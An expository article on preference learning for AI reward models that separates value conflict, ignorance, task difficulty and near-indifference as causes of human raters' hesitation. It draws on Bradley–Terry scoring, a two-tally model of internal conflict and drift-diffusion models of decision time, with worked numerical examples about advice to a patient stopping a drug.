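# Telling value conflict apart from ignorance when human raters hesitate

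## What can make a rater slow or unsure?

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's choices. A person, called a rater, reads a question and two answers written by an AI system, then picks the better answer. Older literature on labelling data calls this person an annotator. Developers gather many thousands of these picks and fit a reward model to them, which gives any answer a score. The scores then guide the training of the AI system.

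A rater hesitates on an item when they are slow, report low confidence or indecision, or waver, for example by picking the other answer when shown the same pair again. Hesitation has at least four common causes. Two things the rater cares about may favour different answers (value conflict). The rater may lack a fact or expertise that would settle the matter (ignorance). Reading and judging may take a lot of effort because of length, layout or unclear instructions (a hard task). The answers may also be about equally good (near-indifference).

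Ignorance and value conflict need different remedies, because a fact sheet helps a rater who lacks information but not one who knows the facts and still feels torn. Being able to tell these causes apart from outside would therefore be useful. Decision times, reading behaviour, self-reports, repeated questions or added information could help, but how far they can separate the causes is an open question.

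### From paired choices to scores

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) represent a rater's choice as a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the answer the rater chose, and $y^-$ is the answer the rater rejected. The triple doesn't include time or confidence, so a choice made in two seconds is recorded the same way as one made after struggling for four minutes.

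To turn such triples into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $R$ and ties the chance of a choice to the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,A) - R(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance for each answer. A lead of 1 means 73 percent for the leader, and a lead of 2 means 88 percent. Only the lead matters: adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded picks likely, by minimising the average of

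$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big)$$

over all triples. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, that pick adds only about 0.13 to the loss. If it puts the chosen answer 2 points behind, the pick adds about 2.13, and training moves the scores accordingly. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for reward models that learn from pairs.

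Pukdee and colleagues proved that minimising this loss makes the scores match how often raters actually prefer one answer to the other in each pair, as closely as a single set of scores allows. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, with more frequent pairs counting for more. If raters split evenly on two different pairs of answers, the ideal Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives both pairs a score difference of zero, whatever the reason for each split.

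The Bradley–Terry model rests on assumptions that its users know to be rough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, one number per answer determines them, only the difference between the numbers counts, and it doesn't matter who is judging. If raters prefer A to B 70 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C about 84 percent of the time, and no scores can fit a cycle in which they prefer C to A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the fair point that nobody has to believe human values really are single numbers, because the model is only a local approximation to a messier process. But the approximation leaves out the part of that process that would show why a rater hesitates.

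### One pair of answers, four reasons to hesitate

A patient writes that he has been on a drug for two years, dislikes the side effects and wants to stop. Answer A states bluntly that the illness may return, perhaps worse than before, and that he should stop only under a doctor's supervision. Answer B begins with sympathy about the side effects and gives the risks late, in soft words.

A pharmacist might read both answers in this pair carefully and still hesitate. She knows the drug, sees that A is more candid and B is kinder, and thinks a frightened patient needs candour and kindness about equally. Her hesitation is value conflict, so more facts about the drug would not help her.

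The answers could instead differ on a point of fact. In A, the patient reads that he must reduce the dose over six weeks, and in B that he can stop tomorrow. A rater who has never heard of the drug cannot tell which advice is safe. He cares only about the patient's safety, so his values don't conflict. He hesitates out of ignorance, which a minute with the drug's leaflet would resolve.

A task can be hard because of how the answers are written. If each answer runs to two thousand words and the sentence about stopping is buried in a paragraph on diet, even the pharmacist will be slow. She will also be slow if she can't tell from the guidelines whether tone counts. A rater can also be nearly indifferent, as when both answers give the same advice in the same tone and differ only in the order of two sentences. The rater could pick either and would not mind being overruled.

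The conflict between candour and kindness is well studied. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a 2020 model of polite speech by Yoon and colleagues, in which a speaker weighs informational utility (getting the truth across) against social utility (sparing the listener's feelings), along with how the speaker wants to come across. Mixing weights combine these parts into one total for each possible utterance. The model describes what people end up saying well, but it can't represent a speaker who gets stuck, because the weights always produce a total.

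The four raters may look much the same from outside. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), a paper on how to represent annotators' uncertainty, lists borderline examples, difficult tasks and unclear guidelines as factors that can affect an annotator's certainty, so a low confidence rating alone does not identify the cause. The same problem arises in medicine. Redelmeier and Shafir found in 1995 that some doctors who would prescribe the only available drug prescribed nothing when a second drug was also available, because they had difficulty deciding between the two. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) cites this as an example of decision conflict, but doctors might also put off the choice because they find the two drugs nearly equivalent or do not know which is better.

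### Conflict and indifference in numbers

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the clearest formal account of the difference between conflict and indifference. Flanigan and Si start from the premise that one person may judge by several priorities at once, each with its own authority. They built their model for judging whole decision rules, such as a rule for who receives a kidney. Much of the paper therefore concerns priorities like equality, where the judgment of one case depends on what the rule does in other cases. Comparing a single pair of answers needs only the simpler situation they call perfect separability, where the pair can be judged on each priority without considering other cases.

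In that situation each priority $j$ contributes a number $\delta_j$ between −1 and 1, positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. It also has a weight $\omega_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The important step comes next. The model does not add everything into one sum. It keeps one tally for A and another for B:

$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\delta_j, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\delta_j, 0)$$

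From the tallies come two quantities:

$$r = s^+ + s^-, \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-$$

The sum $r$ is the valence: how much is at stake for this person in total, whichever way it points. The difference $\kappa$ is the net direction, for which Flanigan and Si use the word "decisiveness". Two thresholds, $\tau_r$ and $\tau_\kappa$, then sort the person's state:

- If $r < \tau_r$, the person is indifferent.
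- If $r \ge \tau_r$ and $|\kappa| < \tau_\kappa r$, the person is in conflict.
- If $r \ge \tau_r$ and $|\kappa| \ge \tau_\kappa r$, the person prefers A when $\kappa$ is positive and B when it is negative.

Because of the product $\tau_\kappa r$ in the second and third lines, a larger lead is needed when the stakes are higher. A lead that settles a minor matter may not settle a grave one.

In the patient example, suppose the two priorities, candour and kindness, each have a weight of one half. For the pharmacist, candour pulls towards A with +0.8 and kindness pulls towards B with −0.8. Each tally is then 0.4, so $r = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 0$. For the two near-identical answers, let the pulls be +0.05 and −0.05. Each tally is then 0.025, so $r = 0.05$ and $\kappa$ is again 0. The pulls cancel in both cases, so someone who sees only the difference can't tell the cases apart.

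Exact ties are rare, so the table adds three pairs in which A leads by the same small amount, to check that the point holds without ties. Both thresholds are 0.25, the value Flanigan and Si used in one set of their simulations.

| Candour, kindness | Tally for A | Tally for B | Valence $r$ | Net direction $\kappa$ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8, −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | conflict |
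| +0.05, −0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0 | indifference |
| +0.8, −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | conflict |
| +0.2, 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | indifference |
| +0.4, −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | prefers A |

The last three rows show a conflicted rater, an indifferent one and one with a plain preference, all with a net direction of 0.10. A Bradley–Terry model uses only that number, so it assigns all three the same chance of picking A.

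Flanigan and Si prove more generally that models that score each option and compare the scores with some noise, such as Bradley–Terry, are exactly the special case of their model in which every priority is perfectly separable and both thresholds are zero. The positive part of any number minus its negative part equals the number, so $s^+ - s^-$ equals the weighted sum $\sum_j \omega_j \delta_j$, which is a difference between two scores. Valence is the same sum with the minus signs removed, $\sum_j \omega_j |\delta_j|$. When both thresholds are zero, valence does not affect the choice, and indifference and conflict cannot occur.

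Response time may not distinguish the pharmacist from the indifferent rater. In the drift-diffusion model, the usual psychological account of decision times, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for one option. If the build-up depends only on the net balance of evidence between the options, both should be slow.

Flanigan and Si connect the idea of keeping two tallies to earlier work by the psychologists Cacioppo and Berntson, who argued in 1994 that positive and negative evaluations are not two ends of one scale. Flanigan and Si also went through 20 interview transcripts from a study of kidney allocation by Keswani and colleagues, in which each participant talked through three choices between two patients. They found at least one sign of indecision in 18 of the 20 transcripts, and signs on two or more of the three choices in 8. One participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after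 making this decision", which is hard to read as indifference. But the signs they coded for included hedging, self-correction and statements of difficulty, and a person who lacked medical knowledge would show those too. The interviews therefore establish that hesitation is common in such choices, but they are weaker evidence that the hesitation reflects value conflict.

Another weakness is that nobody has measured the thresholds for raters of AI answers, and they presumably vary from person to person. When a case falls between clear conflict and clear indifference, its label depends on where one sets the thresholds.

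An earlier experiment tests the rival view, that people are undecided only when the options are about equal. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose. Another group of 62 could also opt to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 percent. If they saw the patients as equal in those cases, splitting the coin flips evenly between the patients should reproduce the forced group's result. Instead, it gives the more popular patient 77 percent of the votes, against 83 percent in the forced group. Leaving out the coin flips gives 89 percent, which does not match either. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, the figures fit if about 71 percent of the undecided answers would have gone to the more popular patient had people been forced to choose.

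So the undecided people had leanings, but it is less certain that they also felt torn, because a preference too slight for a firm choice would produce a similar pattern. McElfresh and colleagues write several possible explanations as formulas. In one, people are undecided when the options differ little in value. In others, they are undecided when both options are bad, or when both are very attractive. In the conflict version, a person is undecided unless one option beats the other on every feature by some margin. They also mention moral psychologists' finding that people sometimes do not want to "play god" and would rather somebody else took responsibility. A rater of medical answers might well feel that way, and this reluctance doesn't fit neatly into any of the four causes.

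The list leaves out ignorance. Participants saw three facts about each patient (age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents), and some of the coin flips may have come from people who wanted to know more.

### Ignorance as spread around an estimate

Flanigan and Si's model has no state for ignorance either. Its four states are a preference for A, a preference for B, conflict and indifference, and Flanigan and Si assume that the person knows how strongly each priority supports each option. A rater who has never heard of the drug is in none of these states. He has an estimate of how much better A is than B, but knows it may be badly off.

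A rater's uncertainty is naturally represented as probability spread across the possible answers. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili will give each answer a 50 percent chance, the same as for heads or tails on a coin. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but nothing can remove the uncertainty about the coin before it is tossed. They call the reducible kind epistemic and the irreducible kind aleatoric. Their subject is learning algorithms, but the idea of epistemic uncertainty also applies fairly well to raters.

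In the case of the patient who wants to stop, suppose the rater thinks stopping at once is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous, the advice to cut the dose slowly is better by 0.8. If it is harmless, the other answer is better by 0.8, because cutting the dose slowly puts the patient through six more weeks of side effects for no benefit. The average difference is 0, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 0.8. After the rater reads the leaflet, the difference is either +0.8 or −0.8, and the standard deviation falls to 0. The leaflet is worth 0.4 on average on this scale, because without it the rater picks the worse answer half the time and loses 0.8 each time. The same leaflet is worth nothing to the pharmacist, because it leaves both pulls of 0.8 unchanged.

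The two-tally model mislabels this rater whichever way he enters his uncertainty. If he first averages over the two possibilities, safety favors neither answer, both tallies are zero, and the model classifies him as indifferent. If he instead enters each possibility in its own tally, weighted by its 50 percent chance, he gets 0.4 on each side, the same as the pharmacist, and the model classifies him as conflicted.

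The source of a rater's uncertainty matters when somebody can delay the decision or gather more information. The developer who commissions the ratings usually can, for example by sending a pair that stumps lay raters to a pharmacist. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common Bayesian position that an agent who must decide now should act on its probabilities, wherever the uncertainty comes from. That seems correct for a rater who faces two buttons and has no way to look anything up.

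Facts may fail to remove a value conflict, but that does not make it aleatoric uncertainty. Nothing about the pharmacist's case is random, and she might still settle it by thinking longer about what the patient needs. Ignorance, meanwhile, does not always cause hesitation, because a rater who is unaware of his ignorance will be quick and sure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

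### Unclear instructions and missing facts

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers with experience of annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble, which cut across the four causes, and three of them bear on hesitation. Ambiguity means the instructions do not contain enough information to determine the label, impossibility means the data do not, and subjectivity means the label depends on the annotator's own values, beliefs or assumptions.

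If the guidelines never mention tone, the pharmacist's problem is partly ambiguity, and it belongs with the hard task because someone can fix it by rewriting the instructions. If the patient never named his drug, the problem is impossibility. That is a kind of ignorance, since a missing fact would settle the judgment, but an unusual kind, because the pharmacist's expertise doesn't help. Harvey and colleagues recommend reprocessing or filtering the data in such cases, whereas the remedy for ordinary ignorance is to find a better-informed rater or supply the fact.

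Subjectivity is easy to confuse with value conflict. A rater who thinks that candour always comes first makes a subjective judgment in five seconds, whereas conflict requires the same person to hold two strong considerations. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions or a finer set of labels as the remedy for subjectivity, and this also works on conflict, but only in a limited sense. A rule that accuracy outranks warmth will make the pharmacist faster and her labels more uniform, but it will not change her opinion of what the patient needed to hear. The reward model will then learn the rule-writer's priority.

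The two remaining sources are error, where the annotator does not follow the instructions, and identity, where the wrong sort of annotator did the work, such as an AI system on a task meant to capture human preferences. Neither implies hesitation. The interviewees often attributed errors to fatigue or to shortcuts such as judging by keywords, and shortcuts make people faster. Near-indifference is not one of the five sources, probably because the scheme covers labels that miss a true value, and choosing either of two equally good answers is hardly a mistake.

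Misjudging the source of hesitation can harm raters as well as data. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which annotation managers treated low agreement as error, rejected many annotators' work and did not pay them. Widespread low agreement is more likely due to instructions or items that nobody could have handled well.

### One rater's hesitation and many raters' disagreement

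Much of the literature measures agreement across a group of raters and uses it to draw conclusions about hesitation in individual raters. This is risky because raters can disagree without any of them hesitating, or hesitate and still agree.

Raters can disagree without hesitating. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators judge whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 on items where all five agreed and 4.67 on items that split them three to two. Confidence falls as disagreement rises, but it was still fairly high on the split items, and Riedler and colleagues conclude that disagreement can come from competing readings that people hold with confidence. Raters who agree can also hesitate, as when five pharmacists all agonise over the patient's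 case and all narrowly favour candour.

A reward model that pools everybody's picks also loses this distinction. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of two annotators, one who strongly prefers hot coffee and one who strongly prefers cold. Their pooled choices come out near 50 percent over wide ranges of temperature, and a model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys. Similarly, if a hundred raters compared the two answers to the patient, each answer might get fifty picks for several reasons. Fifty raters might be sure that candour matters more and fifty that kindness does, or all hundred might feel torn, know nothing about the drug, or not care. The frequency is the same in every case, and so, by the result of Pukdee and colleagues, is the best-fitting score difference.

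Some of the reasons raters disagree with each other also make a single rater hesitate, but the two sets of reasons are not identical. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a hand analysis of pairs of AI answers on which annotators differed, traces the differences to underspecified prompts, style (such as format), refusals by the AI system, and errors. An underspecified prompt may make one rater waver between two readings, but it may also lead two raters to settle immediately on different readings, each unaware that another was possible.

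*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model that, in its basic form, splits the error in a label into three parts: one that belongs to the item, one that belongs to the annotator and persists over time, and one that changes from one occasion to the next. Long or technical texts raise the first part, lack of expertise the second, and fatigue or distraction the third. In one illustration, an annotator without medical expertise twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false. Ignorance produces a consistent wrong answer in that case, while the wavering in the paper's examples comes from tiredness. The model has no term for a conflict between two values within one annotator, so the effects of such a conflict would have to appear in one or more of the three parts.

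The causes also occur together. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. They stress that these interact, so the same text can be clear under one task and ambiguous under another. Within a single rater, one cause can also lead to another. Two very long answers make a rater skim and miss what is in them, so the difficulty of the task causes ignorance. Length can also keep the rater from noticing that the answers are essentially the same.

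Conflict and ignorance can occur together, and simple labels handle such cases badly. Suppose kindness pulls towards the gentle answer with a steady −0.4, while candour pulls towards the blunt one with +0.8 if stopping the drug is dangerous and +0.2 if it is not. With equal weights and the earlier thresholds, a rater who knows of the danger prefers the blunt answer ($\kappa = 0.2$, above the threshold of 0.15). A rater who knows there is no danger prefers the gentle answer ($\kappa = -0.1$, larger in size than the threshold of 0.075). A rater who does not know, and uses the average pull of +0.5 for candour, has a valence of 0.45 and a net direction of 0.05, which is inside the zone of conflict. This rater will feel torn between candour and kindness and will say so if asked, but a sentence beside the answers stating whether stopping the drug is dangerous would settle the choice.

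## Why does a hard choice take longer?

The pharmacist torn between candour and kindness decides slowly, and so does the rater who finds two answers almost identical. The drift-diffusion model explains both delays by the same mechanism, a running tally of noisy evidence. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares the process to a tug-of-war, in which a much stronger side wins quickly and nearly every time, while an even contest lasts longer and either side may win.

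The idea comes from statistics. In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test that stops collecting data once they favour one of two hypotheses strongly enough. In 1978 Roger Ratcliff adapted the model to explain why people's errors tend to be slow. It has since fitted data on perception, memory and preference. Neuroscientists have also recorded activity in monkeys' brains that rises noisily to a fixed level just before the animal responds.

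### A tally and two boundaries

Suppose a rater compares answers A and B. The tally $X$ starts at zero, and positive values favour A. In each short interval $dt$ it changes by

$$dX = v\,dt + dW$$

The drift $v$ is the average evidence for A over B per unit of time. It is large if the rater finds A much better, negative if the rater finds B better, and zero if there is no net preference. The term $dW$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $dt$. The rater picks A when $X$ reaches the boundary $+a$ and B when it reaches $-a$. A cautious rater has a large $a$, and so waits for more evidence before answering.

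The model has two further parameters, the starting point and non-decision time. The tally need not start at zero. If a rater tends to repeat the last response, it starts closer to the boundary for that response. Non-decision time is the time spent on anything other than weighing the options, such as finding them on the screen and pressing the button, and it is added to the time the tally takes to reach a boundary.

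For a tally that starts at zero, the chance of picking A and the mean decision time, leaving out non-decision time, are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The time formula follows from the choice formula. The tally moves by $v$ per unit of time on average, so its average position when it stops is $v\,E[T]$. It stops at $+a$ with probability $P$ and at $-a$ otherwise, so its average stopping position is also $a(2P-1) = a\tanh(av)$. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by $v$ gives the mean time.

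With $a = 1$ and $v = 1$, the rater picks A 88 percent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. With $v = 0.1$, the rater picks A 55 percent of the time and takes 1.00 units. The weaker preference makes the choice almost a coin toss but adds only about a third to the mean time, which never exceeds $a^2$ however close the options are. Greater caution raises this limit. With $a = 2$, the same drop in $v$ roughly doubles the mean time, from 1.93 to 3.95.

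The choice formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score difference of $2av$. An 88 percent preference for A may therefore come from a hasty rater with a strong preference ($a = 1$, $v = 1$) or from a cautious one whose preference is half as strong ($a = 2$, $v = 0.5$). Both raters choose A equally often, but the cautious one takes four times as long, so some reward learning methods use decision times.

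### Where each cause enters

The simplest mapping counts the extra reading in a hard task as non-decision time. Value conflict and near-indifference both lower the drift, because both leave little net preference. Caution is separate from the four causes but can accompany any of them, for example when a mistake could harm a patient or cost the rater their pay. The table changes one parameter at a time. Its last row doubles the variance of the noise, which is one way to represent ignorance.

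| Change | Possible reason | Chance of picking A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($a = 1$, $v = 1$) | clear preference | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Non-decision time up by 0.5 | more to read | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Boundary up to 1.5 | more caution | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| Drift down to 0.1 | conflict or near-indifference | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Noise variance up to 2 | ignorance, if it only adds noise | 0.73 | 0.46 |

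Three of the changes slow the rater, but they affect the choices differently. Wider boundaries make choices more consistent, while lower drift makes them less consistent. Longer non-decision time delays even the fastest responses without changing the choices. A researcher with many choices and response times from comparable items can therefore look for the parameter values that best fit both.

*Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024) is an example of such a fit. Participants chose between items that stood for different moral values, and the researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched the value the participant had rated more highly in a questionnaire. The drift captured how quickly evidence built up for the more valued option. In the best-fitting version of the model, caution depended on the type of item and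 on whether the items concerned virtues or vices. Non-decision time also depended on the type of item, because some types were wordier. The researchers dropped the few trials on which the questionnaire scores tied, since neither choice could count as correct, but those would be some of the most interesting trials in a study of hesitation.

Counting reading as non-decision time works for short items but is doubtful for long ones. Krajbich defines non-decision time as time that involves no evaluation of the options, and a rater who reads two answers of two thousand words each is surely forming an opinion while reading. Some of the effect of length will then show up as low drift or a wide boundary. Unclear guidelines don't fit the mapping well either, because a rater who wonders whether tone counts is neither reading nor yet comparing the answers.

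Fitting also needs more data than most rating projects collect. A single decision gives one choice and one time, and the times vary widely by chance. In the example with $a = 1$, the mean time is 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.58 when $v = 1$, and 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.81 when $v = 0.1$, so a slow answer could easily come from a rater with a clear preference. The researcher has to group similar items before fitting, and if a group mixes torn raters with indifferent ones, the fit returns an average over both.

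The model is also limited because its unit of evidence is arbitrary. As Krajbich explains, multiplying drift, boundary and noise by the same number changes nothing observable, so researchers must fix one of them, usually the noise. Fixing the noise can hide the cause of a change. If a rater's noise variance doubles while the fit holds it at 1, the drift and the boundary both appear to fall by about 30 percent. The rater then looks less careful, although the only change is that the evidence has become noisier.

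### Why equal net drift hides conflict

In the earlier comparison, a conflicted rater (pulls of +0.8 and −0.6) and an indifferent one (+0.2 and 0) had the same net direction of 0.10. If the drift equals the net direction and the other parameters are the same for both, each rater picks A 55 percent of the time and takes 1.00 units on average. The parameters determine the entire distribution of times, so the two distributions are also identical, and neither more data nor a better fitting method would tell the raters apart.

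Response times can distinguish conflict from near-indifference only if conflict changes something besides the net drift. A torn rater may see more at stake and wait for more evidence, which would make conflict slower than near-indifference. Conflict could also make the evidence noisier, which might have the opposite effect. In decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993 and which is related to the drift-diffusion model, evidence fluctuates because attention moves between the options' attributes. The evidence favours A while the pharmacist thinks about candour and B while she thinks about kindness. With pulls of 0.8, her tally swings much more widely than that of a rater whose pulls are 0.05, so it may reach a boundary sooner.

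Some evidence supports the faster version. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, list among earlier findings that people choose faster when the options have high attribute disparity, as when each option wins on a different attribute. The data they used for their own simulations came from snack choices, in which people had rated each snack for pleasure ($P$) and nutrition ($N$). With $w_P$ and $w_N$ as a person's weights for the two attributes, the disparity between snacks $i$ and $j$ is

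$$D = \frac{\left|w_N(N_i-N_j) - w_P(P_i-P_j)\right|}{\sqrt{w_P^2+w_N^2}}$$

The difference in overall value adds the two weighted contributions, whereas disparity subtracts one from the other. The value difference is 0 for both the evenly torn pharmacist, with weights of one half and pulls of +0.8 and −0.8, and the near-identical answers, but the disparity is 1.13 for the pharmacist and only 0.07 for the answers. When the pulls oppose each other, the disparity's numerator equals the valence in Flanigan and Si's model. When both attributes favour the same option, the two measures differ, because much can be at stake while the disparity is small.

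Choosing between a tasty snack and a healthy one is a mild conflict, and a person who isn't troubled by it has little reason to become more cautious, so the finding may not carry over to medical advice. Experiments that deliberately vary the conflict are a better test.

Net drift also doesn't account for people deciding faster between two good options than between two poor ones. In *Value Certainty in Drift-Diffusion Models of Preferential Choice*, Lee and Usher (2021) give the example that people choose faster between options rated 0.9 and 0.8 than between options rated 0.2 and 0.1, although the difference is the same. Raters may therefore hesitate longer over two bad answers than over two good ones without being more torn or less informed.

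### Ignorance as noise and as weak evidence

It seems natural to represent ignorance as noise, since a rater who knows little about a drug will get erratic evidence from thinking about it. With a noise variance of $s^2$ instead of 1, the formulas become

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right)$$

Doubling the variance lowers the chance of picking A from 88 to 73 percent, which is plausible, but it also cuts the mean time from 0.76 to 0.46. Larger random steps carry the tally over a boundary sooner, and more often the wrong one. If ignorance only increased the variance, people who knew less would answer faster. Studies of how sure people are about their own tastes mostly find the opposite.

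Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, ran two such studies. In the first, 37 students saw pictures of 200 snacks and rated how pleased they would be to eat each one, then how sure they were of that rating. Each snack appeared three times in a long shuffled series, so that participants would not try to reproduce their earlier answers. After excluding 11 people who had not done the task properly, Lee and Coricelli found that ratings people felt surer of varied less across the three rounds (a median correlation of −0.245 between certainty and inconsistency), so stated certainty gives some indication of how stable a judgment is.

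The link with time was weaker. In the first round, people took slightly longer over snacks they were less sure about (a mean correlation of −0.104 between certainty and time). The link vanished in the second round and reversed in the third, while the average rating time fell from 4.75 to 3.58 seconds. Lee and Coricelli suggest that ratings of the uncertain items sped up more than the others as people became surer of them. Their item-by-item figures fit that explanation, but the correlations are tiny.

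In the second study, 50 people recruited online rated 150 snacks and chose between 100 pairs, which Lee and Coricelli had matched to make the choices hard. The researchers excluded six people. Participants were more confident in a choice when they were surer of the two ratings, and they chose faster when the ratings were further apart. They also chose slightly faster when they were surer of the ratings, but this difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.586$). The paper's discussion lists faster choice among the effects of certainty, but this result alone does not support that.

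Lee and Usher provide better evidence. They pooled four snack studies with 191 participants, including Lee and Coricelli's choice data. People were slower and less consistent when they were less sure of the options' values. They were also faster when they were surer of the higher-rated option than of the lower-rated one. Lee and Usher compared six versions of the drift-diffusion model that differ in where uncertainty enters.

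| Where uncertainty enters | Choices when unsure | Times when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the classic model) | no change | no change |
| More noise | less consistent | faster |
| Wider boundary | more consistent | slower |
| More noise and a wider boundary | less consistent | slower |
| Drift: value difference divided by joint uncertainty | less consistent | slower |
| Drift: each value divided by its own uncertainty | usually less consistent | usually slower |

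The version in the last row fitted best. Its drift is

$$v = d\left(\frac{\mu_1}{\sigma_1} - \frac{\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\right)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the values of the options, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the person's uncertainties about them, and $d$ is a scaling factor. Lee and Usher estimated that this version best describes about 52 percent of people, against 26 percent for the classic model. It was also the only one to reproduce the effect of being surer about one option than the other. The classic model beat the remaining four, including two that predict the right direction for both choices and times.

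Suppose the values are 0.8 and 0.6 and $d = 1$. If both uncertainties are 1, the drift is 0.2. If both are 2, the drift falls to 0.1, so the choice becomes slower and less consistent. If only the better option has an uncertainty of 2, the drift is 0.4 minus 0.6, or −0.2, and the person leans towards the option they rate lower but know better. A rater who is unsure about one of two answers might likewise prefer the familiar one, and a reward model would record that choice as a preference for the answer's content. Lee and Coricelli found a modest effect of this kind. The difference in certainty helped to predict choices even after they accounted for the difference in ratings, but its effect was about a ninth as large as that of the ratings.

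The method is less reliable for diagnosing individuals. Lee and Usher used the real ratings to simulate participants from each version of the model, then checked whether the fitting procedure identified the right version. It did so for 52.5 percent of the simulated participants on average, compared with 16.7 percent expected from guessing. It attributed nearly half of those with extra noise to the classic model. It also often confused the version with a wider boundary and more noise with the version that divides the value difference by the joint uncertainty, which is mathematically similar. Lee and Usher left non-decision time out of the comparison because they saw no reason why seeing a snack or pressing a button should take longer when the snack's value is uncertain. That is reasonable for pictures of snacks, but a rater who doesn't understand a term in a written answer may reread the sentence,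 so ignorance could lengthen the reading as well.

To explain why uncertainty would weaken the drift, Lee, Daunizeau and Pezzulo (2023) propose in *Evidence or Confidence* that people stop deliberating when they are confident enough, rather than when the raw evidence reaches a fixed amount. Two streams of evidence can favour A by the same average margin while one fluctuates far more than the other. With the more erratic stream, a person takes longer to become equally confident. The confidence they require falls over time because deliberation takes effort, so they may eventually settle for a choice they are unsure about. This account avoids the odd prediction that poor evidence speeds people up.

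A person may hesitate when rating a snack because they have never tasted it (ignorance) or because it is delicious and unhealthy (conflict). Asking how certain they are of the rating does not distinguish the two, but it does help separate uncertainty from indifference. Lee and Coricelli noticed that some middling ratings came with low certainty and others with high certainty, so people sometimes chose the middle of the scale because they didn't know and sometimes because they were sure the snack was middling.

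### When the size of the difference is unknown

The models so far describe how the tally behaves, but not when a sensible person would stop. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, derive the stopping rule from the costs and benefits of further thought. Constant boundaries suit a person who knows how much better one option is, but not which one it is. If the tally is still near zero after a long time, this person attributes that to noise and continues as if they had just started.

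Raters rarely know the size of the difference in advance. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore assume that the person starts with a normal distribution of beliefs about the value of each option, with variance $\sigma_0^2$. The person pays a constant cost per unit of time and receives noisy signals of the true values. After time $t$ the variance of their belief about each option is

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^2 + t/\alpha^2}$$

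where $\alpha$ measures how noisy the signals are. The person stops when the expected difference between the options exceeds a threshold, and Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the best threshold falls towards zero over time. If the tally is still near zero after long thought, the person concludes that the options are probably about equally good and that further thought isn't worth its cost.

When one person makes many decisions and their initial beliefs are accurate on average, their slower decisions are more likely to involve small differences in value between the options and less likely to be correct. An observer therefore also has some reason to read a slow answer as near-indifference, but that reading would mistake the pharmacist's conflict for indifference.

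Response times also aren't comparable across topics. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of choosing between two houses and choosing between two lunches, with the same difference in value in each pair. They expect people to take longer over the houses because their initial beliefs about houses are more spread out. If $\alpha = 1$ and the initial variance is 9 for a house and 1 for a lunch, one unit of thought cuts the variance by 8.1 for the house but only 0.5 for the lunch. A developer who compared raw response times on medical questions and jokes could mistake a difference in prior knowledge for a difference in preference strength.

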